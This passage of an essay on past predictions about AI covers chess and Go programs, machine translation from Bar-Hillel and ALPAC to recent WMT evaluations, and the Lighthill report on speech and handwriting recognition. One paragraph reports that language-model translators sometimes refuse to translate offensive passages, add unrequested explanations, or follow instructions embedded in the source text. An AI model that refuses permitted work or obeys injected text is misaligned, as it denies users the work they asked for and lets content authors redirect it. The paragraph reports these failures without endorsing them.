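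The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. The worst order saves nothing, while the best order, with the strongest move always first, reduces the number of final positions from *bᵈ* to about *b*^(*d*/2), or just under twice that when *d* is even. With 38 legal moves in each position and a search 12 moves deep, the full search has about 9 × 10¹⁸ final positions. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, would have needed more than 1,400 years to search them all. In the best case there are about 6 billion, which would have taken it thirty seconds. Real programs come fairly close to the best order by trying captures first and by starting with whatever looked best in a shallower search. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but the program can search up to twice as deep with the same effort.

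Deep Blue judged a position by adding up scores for thousands of features beyond the count of pieces, such as the safety of the king, and the team set many of the weights with help from grandmasters. This formula was still crude compared with a grandmaster's understanding, but deep search made up for much of what it missed, so the play was not as crude as Dreyfus's reasoning implied it should be. According to a 1997 commentary on the Washington Examiner site, Deep Blue's only earlier win over Kasparov, in the first game of the 1996 match, had come from brute tactical calculation, but in the second game of the rematch it won without "fancy tactics" and seemed to play like a human.

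For many years, no human player has had a realistic chance in a match against the best chess programs. Dreyfus had written of search programs that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", which may be true of odd positions composed to fool a program but is false of whole games. His mistake was to assume that the subtlety of good play must come from a subtle evaluation.

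### Go

Go was a harder test of the same argument. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Even in the best case for alpha-beta pruning, a search 12 moves deep at Deep Blue's speed would take four weeks in Go, compared with thirty seconds in chess.

Evaluating positions was an even bigger obstacle. In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful first estimate of who is winning. In Go, all stones are worth the same, and who is winning depends on which groups will survive. One group's survival may depend on whether a neighbouring group can be captured, which may depend on the first group or on a stone at the far side of the board. A crude formula was not enough for these mutually dependent judgements, which Dreyfus had described. Programmers tried for decades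 to write a good one but never produced a program that could challenge professionals. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also studied computer Go, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He added that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. He was right about the programs of the time, but computers beat top human players about eighty years sooner than he suggested.

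In 2006, Go programs began to judge a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting how often each side won. This method took them to strong amateur level. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had pioneered it, guessed that beating a top professional without a head start might take another ten years.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1 in Seoul. AlphaGo combined search with two kinds of neural network. The first suggested promising moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The second estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and DeepMind trained it on the results of such self-play games.

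In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned without human games. It started with the rules and a network whose weights were random, so it played poorly at first. For each position the network produced a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who would win. A search used these numbers to decide which sequences of moves to explore, and it usually found better moves than the network had suggested. After each game, training adjusted the weights to bring the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search had selected, and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated over millions of games. DeepMind ran this procedure separately for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and the resulting programs beat the strongest existing ones at all three.

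AlphaZero's network weights came to reflect which arrangements of stones or pieces tended to win. Nobody wrote a definition of a safe group or a piece in danger. The resulting evaluation is not crude, and it doesn't loop. Lighthill's remark that learning was not applicable to chess was accurate in 1972, but 45 years later a learning program was the best in the world.

Dreyfus described skilled play well, and his claim that hand-written evaluation would fail held up for Go, but the forecast he drew from them, that digital computers could make only limited progress at either game, was wrong. In 1968 Papert noted a loose resemblance between the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus saw in human players and the way chess programs choose plausible moves before searching. The resemblance is much closer in AlphaZero, whose network directed its search to the lines worth examining. This let it beat a conventional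 chess program that examined about 60 million positions a second while examining only about 60,000 itself. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that a grandmaster sees the right response without applying rules, and in 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that played fast chess online at grandmaster level with no search at all.

Go programs also had a strange weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program better than any professional, without computer help during play. He used a trick that other researchers had found by training a program to look for flaws. He slowly surrounded one of the machine's groups with a large ring of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, and the program did not defend the group until it was too late. A human player of modest strength would have seen the threat. Machines had still done what critics said they could not,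 since AlphaGo had beaten the best players at ordinary Go. But a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that no competent person would make.

### Why general intelligence did not follow

Simon, who predicted that machines would succeed at chess, had called it "the intellectual game par excellence" and thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", as Ensmenger quotes him. Hofstadter expected that only a generally intelligent program could become champion. Both assumed that chess at the highest level takes the abilities people use for everything else. This is a natural assumption about people, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can reach the same level without most of those abilities.

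In 1950, Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". After 1997 most people restricted the concept, including Deep Blue's makers. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* recalls that the IBM team was quick to say Kasparov played with insight and imagination while their machine just cranked out possibilities.

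In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed commentators' claim that brute-force search was entirely unlike what Kasparov did. He argued that Kasparov's brain must also search through possibilities, with excellent ways of discarding the bad ones. McDermott agreed with the commentators that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but he had a better reason than its use of search, which was that it was too narrow to pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

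Chess programs were narrow because minimax needs a complete list of legal moves, a full view of the position, a way to try moves in memory without committing to them, and a rule for deciding who has won. Chess meets all of these conditions, which are rare in daily life. Dreyfus had warned in 1965 against assuming that techniques from one of his four areas of activity would work in another, and chess proved him right on this point. AlphaZero's training was more general than Deep Blue's hand-tuned formula, but it still depended on exact rules and a clear result.

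Chess may even have held AI research back. Ensmenger argues that competition between programs rewarded faster and deeper search and drew researchers away from ideas with wider uses. McCarthy, who had lost his bet with Levy, complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies to race, which would have taught them some science but mostly produced very fast flies.

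One part of the later work proved useful outside games. Developers now train large language models partly by having them attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding successful attempts, much as AlphaZero learned from wins and losses. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Translation, the other great hope of the 1950s, offered no such check, because a sentence can have many good translations and there is no rule for deciding which attempts succeed.

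## Machine translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, made the best-known argument that computers would never translate well. He began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951 and organised the field's first conference there the following year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he recalled that at that time he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time. He estimated that at the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, and that about three million dollars had been spent on it that year.

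Many of these people were aiming at what Bar-Hillel called fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning output as good as the average qualified translator's, with no human editing. He allowed for the mistakes such translators make, saying that he was "comparing averages only", but still believed he had something close to a proof that the goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

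### The box in the pen

The proof, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is a short appendix to the survey. It depends on a four-sentence story about a boy called John who is very happy to find his toy box. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable an electronic computer to do the same.

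Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant from the rough sizes of the objects, not from grammar, because the sentence is well formed either way. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. No dictionary or program of the time contained this fact about the world. Macklovitch (1995) adds that a machine must also be able to reason from the sizes about what can be inside what.

Most researchers had hoped that the surrounding text would settle the meaning of ambiguous words. In July 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had sent about two hundred acquaintances a memorandum proposing that a machine look at N words on either side of an ambiguous one. He argued that the meaning becomes certain if N is large enough, since a word in the middle of a book is not ambiguous to someone who has read the whole book. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for intelligent readers, and that Weaver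 had applied it to computers without argument. Readers already know the sizes of pens and boxes, and a machine that lacks this knowledge won't get it from more of the same text.

Neighbouring words can also mislead a translation program. If it treats "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing instrument, it will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly.

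When Bar-Hillel put the argument to colleagues, they first asked why nobody could simply give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite, he wrote. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts rather than store them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said no one had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

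This is the weakest step in Bar-Hillel's argument. A finite store of facts and a few rules of inference can produce infinitely many truths about chairs, so their infinite number is no obstacle, and the lack of a proposal in 1960 didn't mean that none was possible. Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He argued that as long as they turned up sometimes, a translation service would need a human editor to match a qualified translator. But that doesn't follow if the comparison is between averages, because a machine that sometimes misread "pen" could make up for it by avoiding mistakes that human translators make.

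Bar-Hillel stated his claim at different strengths. The words "imaginable program" make it a claim about what is possible in principle, but in the same appendix he concluded only that the goal is "out of the question for the foreseeable future". Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he wrote that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. His example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", where a reader needs background knowledge to tell whether the protons are slow too. He called it premature at best to speculate about translating machines that learn.

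He had once been more open to that idea. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that accurate automatic translation was out of the question in the near future because it would take storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two.

### What the ALPAC committee found

The ALPAC committee had to tell three American government agencies whether the translation research they had been funding for about a decade was worth the money, so it collected prices, delays and test scores.

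The most direct evidence came from a reading test by D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research. They compared how well people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's translation system, and that output after a person had edited it. The table gives the results for both machine versions relative to the human translation, as ALPAC reported them.

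| Subject and version | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers could understand a good deal of raw machine output, but reading it was slow and unpleasant. Editing the output helped much less than one might expect, and in the earth sciences it hardly improved comprehension.

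The committee printed samples from four systems, including real cases of Bar-Hillel's problem. In an article on space biology, the Air Force's system turned cells of various tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for cells and cages and another for tissues and fabrics. A system in Italy translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

Machine translation also cost more than human translation. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33. The government's Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that experts judged superior. An average document spent 109 days in the Air Force's system. There was no shortage of human translators either, since the service had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average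 month.

Poor output also costs money after the translation is finished. In 1962 Bar-Hillel priced a page of human translation at £2 and a scientist's time at £1 an hour, and assumed that machine output would add six minutes to each reading. At those rates, each reader loses £0.10 of time per page, so twenty readers cancel out the saving even if the machine translation is free. According to Hutchins's summary in *ALPAC* (1996), the committee also calculated that human translation was cheaper when there were more than about twenty readers.

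The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". This claim covered only the foreseeable future and rested on an economic argument. The committee never called machine translation impossible. It granted that nobody could rule out a sudden success, though it thought one very unlikely, and it printed a letter from Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. It also wanted the scientific study of language by computer to continue, and its chairman, John Pierce, estimated that doing this properly would cost $2.5 to $3 million a year.

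The public took a more drastic message from the report than it contained. Hutchins, a historian of the field, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and left people believing that machine translation was hopeless. He agrees with the committee that the translations were poor, but he faults it for considering only the American government's need to read Russian, ignoring commerce and other languages, and for unfairly comparing general-purpose systems with a 1954 demonstration program built to translate a small set of chosen sentences. He also thinks that American research on machine translation had cost nearer $12 or $13 million than the $20 million people usually quote from the report.

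In his 1972 survey, Lighthill fairly described the state of machine translation at the time. He wrote that it had produced AI's most notorious disappointments and that nothing since 1966 had undermined the American committee's conclusion.

By 1971 Bar-Hillel had softened his position. He still held that a machine could translate well only if it understood the text in an appropriate sense, which leaves open whether a program could ever do so. He was also more willing to accept imperfect translations if their users found them good enough. When he died in 1975, no program could yet do what he had ruled out.

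### From rules to networks

Until the late 1980s, nearly all translation programs followed rules. Linguists wrote dictionaries, procedures for analysing a sentence's grammar, and rules for choosing among meanings. The most successful general system, Systran, descended from one of the four systems whose output the ALPAC committee had printed, and the European Commission began using it in 1976. Rules worked best on text with a narrow range of language. From 1977, a Canadian program called Météo translated weather forecasts into French with little editing, because forecasters use few words and rarely use ambiguous ones.

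Around 1990 researchers at IBM replaced the rules with statistics from the records of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first factor is the probability of the English sentence, which the researchers estimated from English text and which is high for sentences that read like normal English. The second is the probability of the French sentence given the English one. They estimated it from the paired records, and it is high when the words in the two sentences are common translations of each other. Later versions counted whole phrases as well as single words. Google built its translation service on this approach in 2006.

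Bar-Hillel had warned against this statistical approach in 1960. He wrote that a machine should never choose a meaning "on purely frequential reasons", because its output would be smooth and grammatical even when it was wrong, and readers would have no sign of the error. His worry was reasonable, but statistical programs still produced more useful translations than most rule-based ones. They failed on sentences like the one about the pen because they looked at only a few words at a time and had no information about the size of a box.

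Neural networks replaced earlier translation methods between 2014 and 2017. Suppose a current network is translating John's story into German, where a playpen is a *Laufstall* and a writing pen is a *Stift*. The network first turns each word into a long list of numbers, and "pen" starts with the same list in every sentence. In the next step, called attention, the network scores how relevant each other word is to "pen", converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from the other words into the list for "pen" in those proportions. "Toy", "box" and "in" all contribute. The network also receives the position of each word, so a box in a pen and a pen in a box give different results. After dozens of rounds, the list for "pen" in John's story is very different from its list in a sentence about signing a cheque.

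The network then gives every possible next German word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If *Laufstall* scores 5 and *Stift* scores 2, and all other words score so low that they can be ignored, the probability of *Laufstall* is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²) ≈ 0.95

These scores depend on the network's weights, which training on human translations has adjusted to favour *Laufstall* in contexts like this one. Training tends to produce weights that reflect the sizes of things, without anyone entering those sizes, because people write constantly about what they put into what, and such weights help to predict a great many sentences. Researchers have recovered the rough relative sizes of animals from the lists of numbers that such training assigns to the animals' names.

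Large language models correctly translate "pen" as "playpen" in John's story. They also handle new examples, which are a better test, as with the river riddle. In "The crane was in the bathtub", they use the German word for the bird, not the one for the machine. Bar-Hillel was right that the surrounding words are not enough without knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write that knowledge down.

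Bar-Hillel's 1953 guess held up much better than his 1960 proof. A language model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and it learns those weights. Of his two conditions, learning mattered more than storage. The translation networks of 2017 were already far better than the statistical programs they replaced, though they had only around 200 million weights, or less than ten billion bits.

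Some current systems also get around the problem that no rule can tell a good translation from a bad one. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a passage and then refines its own attempts, producing a pool of candidates. Language models then judge the candidates in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament, and the system submits the winner. The team found this much more effective than scoring each candidate separately.

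### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored its translations and those of professional translators, and the scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

Within months, other researchers found two serious problems with the test. First, the raters had judged sentences one at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the same system with human work, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions when they saw whole articles. A program that translates each sentence separately may call a company by one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, which raters can't notice if they see only single sentences. Second, Antonio Toral and his colleagues pointed out that about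 half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Such text is simpler than ordinary Chinese and easier to translate back. The human translators were still ahead on sentences first written in Chinese.

The Microsoft team had reported its test honestly, but the test was too easy to support a claim of parity. In 2020 Läubli and colleagues recommended that anyone making such a claim use professional translators as judges, show them whole documents, and start from texts originally written in the source language.

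### Human translators in the annual rankings

The best continuous record comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers collect new texts for research teams and companies to translate by machine, and human judges score the results. The organisers usually also commission professional translations, called references, which the judges score as if they came from another system.

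In 2024 the human reference translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs (64 percent). The top group consists of the best translation and any others that the judges' scores could not reliably separate from it. In 2025 the human reference was in the top group for 6 of 15 pairs (40 percent), so for the other nine, at least one machine did clearly better than the professional translator. The language pairs and texts change from year to year, so the drop is not an exact measure of progress.

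For some language pairs, WMT also has experts mark every error and grade how serious it is. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reexamined these annotations to see where the human references had ranked.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
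| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

Where the table gives two ranks, the experts scored two human translations. The human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Careless translators can't fully explain this, because the Spanish reference had the smallest share of faulty segments in the table and still ranked below seven other translations.

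A reference translation is one professional's work, probably done to a deadline, and an outstanding translator with more time might beat every machine. But Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, and machines now meet it for everyday and professional prose in widely used languages. He was wrong that machines would never approach such translators, though his more cautious statement, that they would not do so in the foreseeable future, held for about six decades. He said he was not qualified to discuss literary translation, so results on novels and poems don't test his claims. The ALPAC committee was right in 1966 that machine translation of general scientific text, at a quality it would have called useful, was not in prospect.

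WMT presented its latest evaluation in Budapest at the end of October 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges assessed 48 systems in 23 language directions and marked 561,481 errors, just under half of them major. But in planning the event, WMT (2026) had encouraged translators to start from machine output and decided that many language pairs would have no human reference. These choices make the comparison with people less direct, so the result can't simply be added to the series of 7 in 11 and 6 in 15.

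One of the automatic judges entered that year did rank both kinds of human work. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim, Park and Kim report that their language-model judge gave machine output edited by people an average rank of 1.3 over six language pairs, the best of any entry. Translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3 over seven pairs. They caution that such a judge may just favour translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output does. If human judges agree with the ranking, people can still improve on the best machines, though mainly as editors. Bar-Hillel had recommended this partnership since the 1950s, and in 1962 he thought it might sometimes beat purely human translation, because the machine's draft could suggest possibilities a translator would overlook.

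### Where translation still fails

Networks learn from digital text, which is scarce for most of the world's several thousand languages. The 2026 evaluation included translation from English into Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of Italy, and into Northern Sámi, which about 25,000 people speak in the far north of Europe. The conference programme, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists an entry for Northern Sámi and English built from dictionaries and translation rules, the method of the 1960s. Machine translation has not yet overcome Bar-Hillel's barrier for many languages of this size.

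Specialised vocabulary causes trouble even in large languages. The word "consideration" has one meaning in ordinary English and another in a contract, and the correct legal term in the other language may be rare in the training text. Machines now follow a glossary well if someone supplies one. The title of the paper reporting the 2026 terminology task's findings says that the hard part is "finding the terms, not using them".

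Language models also fail in ways that older programs didn't. They sometimes refuse to translate a violent or offensive passage, add unrequested explanations, or follow an instruction in the text instead of translating it. One team at the 2026 conference presented a set of passages to test for refusals and invented content. Another tested whether translations from Turkish, whose pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she", tend to use "he" for people in certain occupations.

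Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth but wrong translations applies more strongly to these systems than to any he knew, because they write so fluently. Automatic scoring programs miss some of the worst errors. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in good reference translations, so that a painting by the little-known Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso, then scored the same machine translation against both versions. A reliable program should give a higher score against the correct reference. The two oldest types of program they tested gave a higher score against the altered one in at least 95 percent of cases, and the two best modern ones did so in about a quarter.

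## The Lighthill report, speech and handwriting

Six years after the ALPAC report, Britain received a similar assessment of AI as a whole. Brian Flowers chaired the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, and in September 1971 he asked James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill was an authority on fluid flow and had never worked in AI. He called his survey a "highly personal view", formed in two months of reading and talking to researchers. He finished it in July 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with four replies.

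*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's private papers to show that the council steered him towards certain conclusions before he began. It also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both points help explain why he was so severe, but neither affects whether his statements about machines were true.

### The combinatorial explosion

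Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading characters or transcribing speech. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, for both "bridge" and "building robots", covered programs that imitated human abilities in a small artificial world. Researchers hoped this work would help the other two categories. Lighthill thought that A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, and that B had failed.

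Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of cases to examine as a problem gets larger. If a program searching for a proof can take any of ten steps at each point, there are 10¹⁰ possible sequences of ten steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. A computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time, which is why he wrote that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The number of cases also grows exponentially when a program must find which of its facts are relevant to a problem. Twenty facts form about a million combinations, and forty form about a trillion.

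Lighthill thought that the programs that worked had avoided the combinatorial explosion because people had given them knowledge that narrowed the search. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments, and whose programmers had supplied a great deal of detailed chemistry. He concluded that problem-solving programs were effective "when and only when" they contained a lot of human knowledge about their subject. A general program would need such knowledge about everything. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table, but said that the explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject.

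Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who wrote the longest of the published replies, objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were using heuristics to deal with it. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large amounts of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet tell how far they would go. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, dated March 1974, makes the same point about heuristics and a better one about knowledge supplied by hand, which Lighthill had treated as a sign of failure. McCarthy saw it as a stage in the research, because researchers had great difficulty finding any good way to represent knowledge of the world in a program, and most of them thought they had to solve this problem before programs could acquire much knowledge by themselves.

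Lighthill was right about exhaustive search, since no computer will ever examine every possible game of chess. But he wrongly assumed that people would always have to put the knowledge in by hand. This was true of nearly every successful program in 1972, but it was already less true by 1990. Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI research group, at Edinburgh, pointed out in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) that experts often can't explain how they do what they do, so programmers who interview them get poor rules. He reported that the largest rule-based system of the time, which had more than 30,000 rules and was in use at Siemens, came from a program that worked out rules from examples.

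Large language models still depend on human intelligence in the sense that they learn from text people wrote. But nobody picks out the relevant facts for them, and AlphaZero learned without any human examples.

### Reading handwriting

Lighthill wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", though he gave no date and did not say that it was impossible. His description was fair for ordinary handwriting but too pessimistic for digits. Japan had already introduced postal codes in 1968, along with Toshiba sorting machines that could read them if people wrote each digit in its own printed box.

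In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained a neural network on 7,291 digits, most cut from handwritten addresses on American mail. The network misclassified 102 of 2,007 new digits, or about 5 percent.

Each digit was a grid of 16 by 16 squares. Even if every square could only be black or white, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷, so no program could check a digit against a list of them all. The network had 9,760 adjustable weights. These formed small detectors, five squares by five, which the network applied all over the image, so it could detect a stroke anywhere after learning it in one corner. The amount of computation needed for training depended on the number of weights and examples, not on the number of possible images. LeCun's team chose how the detectors were arranged, but training determined what they detected.

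By 1998 LeCun's best networks misread fewer than 1 percent of the digits in a standard test of 10,000. In 2012 a Swiss group reached an error rate of 0.23 percent, about the same as people's.

Whole words are harder because the letters run together and vary from writer to writer. In 1997 the United States Postal Service had 55 centres where staff typed in addresses that its machines couldn't read. By 2013 the machines could read about 98 percent of hand-addressed letters, and the service had closed all but one of the centres. In November 2025 the historian Mark Humphries tested Google's Gemini 3 on English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, and it got fewer than 2 percent of the characters wrong. Machines still do worse on damaged pages and on scripts with few transcribed examples. But they can now read handwriting as well as an ordinary adult, and many adults would struggle with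 an 18th-century letter.

### Pierce's attack on speech research

Early predictions about speech recognition were too optimistic. In 1960 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. In 1969 John Pierce, the chairman of the ALPAC committee and a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. He wrote that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away", according to the abstract reproduced by IEEE (2021). He also said that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers".

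Besides his insults, Pierce argued that people do not hear every sound or word distinctly, but guess the rest from a general sense of what a conversation is about. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine for typing out general speech was "simply impossible" unless it had the intelligence and knowledge of language of a native speaker.

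In a draft reply, McCarthy (1969) agreed that typing what someone has said often requires understanding, but noted that nobody yet knew how much speech a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone. A program that takes spoken commands could also use information about which commands make sense. Pierce saw no economic use for programs that recognised a small vocabulary with 95 percent accuracy, but McCarthy expected that computers ten times faster and a few more years' work would make voice control worthwhile for limited purposes. He was about right, as the Bell Laboratories article *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990) dates useful applications from the late 1970s.

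Bell Laboratories had stopped its research on speech recognition after Pierce's letter. Furui writes that it resumed the work several years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Lighthill was harsher than Pierce. He wrote that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He also thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent machines from learning from more and more speakers unless the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. No machine could transcribe ordinary speech in 1972, but "wholly wasted" was an overstatement. Raj Reddy, whose program recognised about 100 words in 1969, went on to lead the group at Carnegie Mellon University that built Harpy. By 1976 Harpy could handle about 1,000 words in continuous sentences on a narrow subject and misunderstood about 5 percent of the sentences.

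### How machines learned to transcribe speech

From the 1970s, speech researchers increasingly used the probability method that IBM later adapted for translation, with recorded sounds in place of the French sentence. Suppose someone in a noisy kitchen says "she peeled a pear", and the sound fits "bear" one and a half times as well as "pear". If people say "she peeled a pear" 300 times as often as "she peeled a bear", the program calculates odds of 200 to 1 in favor of "pear". This is the guessing that Pierce described, but the program uses counts of words rather than an understanding of what they mean.

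A program still could not try every possible sentence individually, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sentences of ten words. But suppose the program estimates the probability of each word from only the word before it. If two partial transcripts reach the same point in the recording and end in the same word, any continuation is equally probable after either, so the program can safely discard the less probable transcript. It never needs to keep more than 10,000 partial transcripts, one for each possible last word. Extending them all by one word takes 100 million comparisons, and a ten-word sentence takes at most a billion. Andrew Viterbi had published this procedure in 1967 for decoding noisy signals. The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described occurs when a program tries every combination separately, which the structure of some problems makes unnecessary.

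The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The table gives the rates that IBM and Microsoft reported for recorded telephone conversations between strangers.

| Year | Company | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
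| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

Speech recognition improved unevenly. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, wrote that programs did reasonably well with careful speakers in quiet places, but that even a little noise could severely reduce their accuracy. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* quotes a later critic, Fortner, as saying that accuracy had "flatlined in 2001 before reaching human levels". This was partly true for most of the 2000s. Around 2011, researchers began using much larger neural networks to interpret the sounds, and error rates fell quickly again.

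Microsoft claimed in 2016 that its program had matched professional transcribers, whose error rate it had measured at 5.9 percent. IBM measured other transcribers more carefully and got 5.1 percent, so the claim was slightly premature. Microsoft's program reached 5.1 percent in 2017, and a University of Sheffield timeline dates the company's renewed claim of parity to August of that year.

These programs transcribed calls they could not have discussed, so Pierce was wrong that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence to transcribe speech. Hofstadter made the same mistake about chess ten years later. Pierce was right that sounds alone are not enough and that general-purpose speech recognition was far away. The limit Lighthill placed on learning was completely wrong. OpenAI trained its Whisper program, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings from a very large number of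 speakers.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems, with results up to March 2026. The best had an average word error rate of 5.42 percent on short English recordings, which included meetings, lectures and business calls. The best result on long recordings was 7.32 percent. The best version of Whisper, which would have led the field a few years earlier, did much worse on both.

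Speech recognition now works well for telephone calls and for speech close to a microphone, but as of mid-2025 it still struggled with lively meetings recorded from across a room. People in meetings interrupt each other, talk at the same time and mutter agreement, and a useful transcript must also show who said what. According to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), the best systems still had error rates above about 20 percent on a well-known set of office meetings when words credited to the wrong speaker also counted as errors.

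### Whether AI split up

Lighthill also predicted the "fission" of AI within 25 years, by 1997. He expected automation researchers to join the engineers and brain modellers to join the biologists and psychologists, while work connecting the two areas lost prestige and then funding.

The field did fragment, and by the 1990s researchers in speech, vision, robotics and language had their own conferences. Many avoided calling their work AI. When the British government revived its support in the 1980s, it used the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which Michie thought was meant to avoid the discredited term. Lighthill told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

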